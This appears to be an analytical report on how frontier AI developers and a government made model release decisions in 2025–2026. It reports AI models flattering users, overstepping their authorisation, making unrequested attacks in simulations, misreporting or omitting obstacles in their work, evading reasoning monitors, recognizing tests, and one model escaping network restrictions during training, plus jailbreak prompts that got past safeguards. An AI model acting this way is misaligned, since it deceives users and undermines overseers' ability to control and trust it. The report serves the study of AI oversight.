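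By this test, the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic are procedures for reaching a judgement. Both require certain reports before a decision, but no measurement blocks a release by itself. xAI's limits are real gates, but the quantities they limit are of doubtful relevance.

A procedure can still improve decisions. Anthropic says its policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with weapons, because staff treated them as a condition of launch. A chief executive who must read a report on residual risk before accepting that risk also can't later claim ignorance. But these benefits depend on management wanting to be careful, and employees would be the first to notice if that changed.

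OpenAI could turn part of its procedure into a gate without waiting for better science, because it already sets an efficacy threshold for each safeguard. If it published those thresholds and required the board committee's consent to release a model whose safeguards missed one, outsiders could see what the company had promised, and someone other than the chief executive would have to approve any exception.

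## Release decisions at frontier developers, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI does not disclose its efficacy thresholds, so outsiders can judge its procedure only by how it handled particular models. Much the same is true of Anthropic. Their best-documented release decisions date from April 2025 to November 2026.

### GPT-4o and the uneasy testers

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

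According to OpenAI's review, published on 2 May, the automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who talk to each new version before launch, felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

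The update passed the tests it faced, so nobody bypassed a rule. But nobody used an override to block the release, as the director does when a nurse notices that nearly all the test messages are in English. The users' approval was also a poor basis for the decision, because people often enjoy being flattered. According to the review, OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, which may have made the problem worse. If so, the training and the user trial both relied on users' approval and missed the same problem.

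OpenAI then changed its rule and committed to treating issues such as deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and user trials look good. It also planned tests for sycophancy.

This gives testers' doubts formal weight but doesn't specify how much doubt is enough to block a release. Some testers will dislike any change of tone, so a company that blocked every update they disliked would never release one. A vague doubt better justifies delaying a release than blocking it, because testers can use the time to write down the conversations that bothered them and engineers can turn these into a test. For GPT-4o, a few days of testing with prompts that invite flattery might well have been enough to reveal the problem.

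### When a danger cannot be ruled out

OpenAI released the GPT-4o update because the evidence against it was weak. A month later, Anthropic treated weak evidence as a reason for caution.

Anthropic's policy required its ASL-3 safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The company applied these safeguards as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. It had not established that the model had this capability, but it could not clearly rule it out, as it had for earlier models. It released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day without the safeguards because it could still rule out the capability for that model.

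On 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that can operate a web browser and other software for its user. The company treated the agent as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definite evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had begun preparing the stronger safeguards in June, when its models were approaching the High threshold.

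These decisions reversed the burden of proof. Suppose a policy requires stronger safeguards for any model that can complete half of a set of dangerous laboratory-planning tasks. A model completes 16 of 40, so its measured rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 25% to 57%. If L and U are the lower and upper ends of the interval and τ is the threshold, there are two possible rules:

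- Someone must show the danger: strengthen the safeguards if L ≥ τ.
- The developer must rule it out: strengthen the safeguards if U ≥ τ.

Here the first rule does not require stronger safeguards, because 25% is below the 50% threshold, but the second does, because 57% is above it. The rules disagree only when the interval contains the threshold, and a larger test can narrow the interval enough for them to agree. If the model completed 160 of 400 tasks, the interval would run from about 35% to 45%, and neither rule would require stronger safeguards.

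The first rule rewards a developer for testing too little, since a small test rarely proves anything. Under the second, a small test costs the developer money and annoys its users, which gives it a reason to test properly. The hospital's limit on missed urgent messages is the second kind of rule, because the supplier has to show that the miss rate is below 1%.

The reversal is harder to apply to dangerous abilities than to missed messages. The interval doesn't account for abilities that better questioning would reveal, so ruling out a danger takes judgement as well as statistics. Ruling one out also gets harder as models improve, until developers treat nearly every new model as dangerous and the threshold no longer distinguishes between them.

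"Cannot rule out" is also a loose standard, since it could describe a 2% or a 60% chance that the model is dangerous. If the safeguards cost 20 units and would prevent 1,000 units of harm from a dangerous model, they are worth having when that chance is above 2%. If they cost 300 units, the chance would have to be above 30%. Neither company published an estimate of this kind.

Both companies released their models. The reversed burden of proof determined which safeguards the models needed, but each company judged for itself whether those safeguards worked.

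### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government stopped a model that Anthropic had already released. Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work.

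On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order gave no details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The controls lasted 18 days, and access returned on 1 July.

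Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order as an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other applies when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will get hold of a product.

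Neither power contains a threshold for what a model may do, and it is doubtful that either covered this case. Mayer Brown points out that the department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who sends a prompt and gets a reply never sees the model's weights or code, so it is hard to call this a "release" of the technology. The government could answer that foreign laboratories can copy some of a model's abilities by training on its replies. An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June to have the order set aside.

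The evidence is also in dispute. Amazon researchers had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards and led it to identify several software flaws and write code to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

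Anthropic had deliberately set its filters to block many harmless requests as well as harmful ones, which it calls a safety margin. It argues that the only requests the Amazon prompts got past the filters were in this margin, meaning that the filters were set to block them but they were harmless.

This is a good argument if Anthropic's tests are right, because attackers could then have got the same help from other models after Fable 5 was withdrawn. But the government has not published its evidence. Asked whether Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", S&P Global (2026) reported.

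Kessler also confirmed that no other departments had reviewed the order. A licence application normally goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but an "is-informed" letter doesn't need their approval, so stopping the model was easier than licensing it. That is reasonable in an emergency, since officials can lift a mistaken suspension but can't undo a cyberattack. A deadline for review would have made it more reasonable, because switching off a product with hundreds of millions of users also does harm.

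Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law with a transparent process and technical criteria. It warned that if one narrow bypass of a model's safeguards were enough for a recall, no developer could release anything, because no known safeguard resists every attempt to bypass it. A developer can be held to a strict standard, such as showing that serious misuse is very unlikely, but requiring it to show that no bypass exists amounts to a ban.

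The suspension ended in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and on 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter, which blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. Nobody appears to have published the test result the filter had to achieve.

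Anthropic and several other companies are now drafting a scale for the severity of such bypasses. It would score how much ability a bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic has not explained how to combine the four scores, or which score would justify a suspension. A simple average would be a mistake, because a bypass that helps with only one kind of attack could still bring down a power grid.

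The order also influenced releases that it didn't cover. On 26 June, another developer released its new models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The official procedure for such previews is voluntary, but Kessler reminded companies that the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow it.

### GPT-6 Astra

On 6 August 2026, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Astra having reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it paused some of the work on the model. The decision began as a precaution, like the one for ChatGPT agent, but in Astra's case the company later found evidence that the model had crossed the threshold.

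Astra's tests came soon after the attack on Hugging Face, which had involved other models. OpenAI had responded to the attack by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August, its largest planned training run and much of the work on Astra were still on hold.

OpenAI also expects its on-call teams to pause an activity if the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors.

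The large training run restarted on 28 August, and on 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. During this test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate trials with experts, it broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the computer, and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

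OpenAI describes success against only one browser and one operating system. So if it relied on the part of its threshold that refers to "many" hardened systems, it interpreted that part cautiously.

The rule then required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI concluded that Astra's did. In tests with prompts designed to get around its training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would still have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. Astra's other protections, including filters and checks on risky accounts, should make the real chance lower. But without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell how narrowly Astra passed or whether a refusal rate of 80% would have stopped the release.

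OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack systems it had no permission to access. The company took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack and placed tempting targets nearby. Sol went for the targets in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI's announcement does not give the number of tests, but if there were 100, Astra's true rate could be as high as 3%.

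The UK AI Security Institute found the opposite ranking. In its simulations, Astra completed an unrequested attack on the software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Astra sometimes did this after being told that anything not on a list was off limits. The institute ran the tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and warned that Astra may have behaved differently because it recognized the simulation.

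OpenAI's test also ran without active safeguards, so their absence alone doesn't explain the difference. The tests used different temptations. OpenAI based its temptations on the attack it had just suffered and was trying hard to prevent, so a good result there is weak evidence about other kinds of attack. The institute tested Astra before its public release, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) has a section on the institute's alignment tests, so OpenAI presumably knew of at least some of these findings when it released the model.

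OpenAI at first let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced security work, and planned to give defenders wider access later. It warned other users that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks. The announcement does not name the person who accepted the remaining risk, although the company's framework gives that decision to its leadership.

On the public record, OpenAI followed its rule on Astra and in some respects went beyond it. It announced its suspicion weeks before it was sure, and it delayed profitable work. The process was weakest at the last step, when the company judged its own safeguards against a standard that nobody else could see.

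### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

In late September, OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The details come from press reports, mainly a Wall Street Journal article that other outlets summarised. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done.

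In tests, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes continued with a task without asking permission, or used outside tools when this was unsafe. It also described its own work inaccurately, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. But it had also become less likely to give up on hard tasks. Jain presented this as a trade-off, because a model trained to push past obstacles may treat a missing permission as another one.

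OpenAI does not appear to have published a threshold for either fault. The press accounts don't report how often GPT-6.1 overstepped its authority, what rate OpenAI would have accepted, or who made the decision. "The bar" may have been a number, a comparison with GPT-6 Astra, or a general impression.

In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that users liked, despite its testers' doubts. After withdrawing the update, it promised to treat deception as a reason to block a launch even when a model does well in other respects. Its decision to withhold a more capable version in September 2026, despite its upcoming annual developer conference, fits that promise.

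An incident that month shows how hard it can be to follow a rule quickly. On 20 September, a different OpenAI model got around the network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later. If this was the kind of alert for which staff have 30 minutes to rule out a real breach, they missed the deadline by about two hours. OpenAI then paused training and other work with tools for its most capable models.

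After withholding GPT-6.1, OpenAI planned to find out why the model had got worse and keep refining it, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable models, after cutting off their internet access. OpenAI was raising money at the time, and its rival Anthropic was days away from selling shares to the public.

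OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) makes it hard to tell whether the company had fixed the problem. According to a passage quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". The system card covers this behavior in a separate section titled "Blocker Deception". Inaccurate reporting was one of the two faults that had kept GPT-6.1 from release.

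GPT-6.2 may still have been much more honest than GPT-6.1. OpenAI compared it with GPT-6, the last version it had released, so the published results don't show how much GPT-6.2 improved on GPT-6.1, which OpenAI withheld. Or OpenAI may have accepted in November a fault like the one it had rejected in September. Publishing GPT-6.1's results on the same tests would show which explanation is right. OpenAI could have avoided the question by fixing a threshold in September.

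Other results make the good scores less reassuring. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models get better at recognizing them. The warning seems right, but the argument doesn't establish how much worse the model actually behaves.

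### The decisions nobody sees

| Case | What people did with the rule | What outsiders cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Released it despite testers' doubts, withdrew it, then changed the rule | The testers' original comments |
| Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent | Applied stronger safeguards before anyone had shown the danger | How likely the companies thought the danger was |
| Claude Fable 5 | The government stopped a model that the developer had passed | The government's evidence, and its test for lifting the order |
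| GPT-6 Astra | Paused work, read the threshold cautiously, restricted the release | The standard for adequate safeguards |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Withheld it | The threshold and the test results |

None of these cases clearly involves someone overriding a written rule to release a model it had blocked. This doesn't show that such overrides are rare. Companies like to announce their precautions, and they can't hide a failure that millions of users notice. If a company quietly accepts a missed threshold and nothing goes wrong, outsiders will probably never hear of it.

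If developers waived a requirement in 10 of 100 releases, and one waiver in ten became public, outsiders would know of one case and might estimate the rate at 1% instead of 10%. They also rarely learn of near misses. If an engineer stops a release the night before launch, the public won't find out unless the company had already promised a date or an employee talks to a journalist.

Most of the evidence also comes from the companies that made the decisions. OpenAI's review of GPT-4o is unusually frank, but OpenAI still chose what to include. Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 suspension is more detailed than the government's, but Anthropic had an interest in defending its product. A developer could correct part of this problem with little effort by publishing how many release reviews it held each year and how many ended in a pass, hold, block or waiver.
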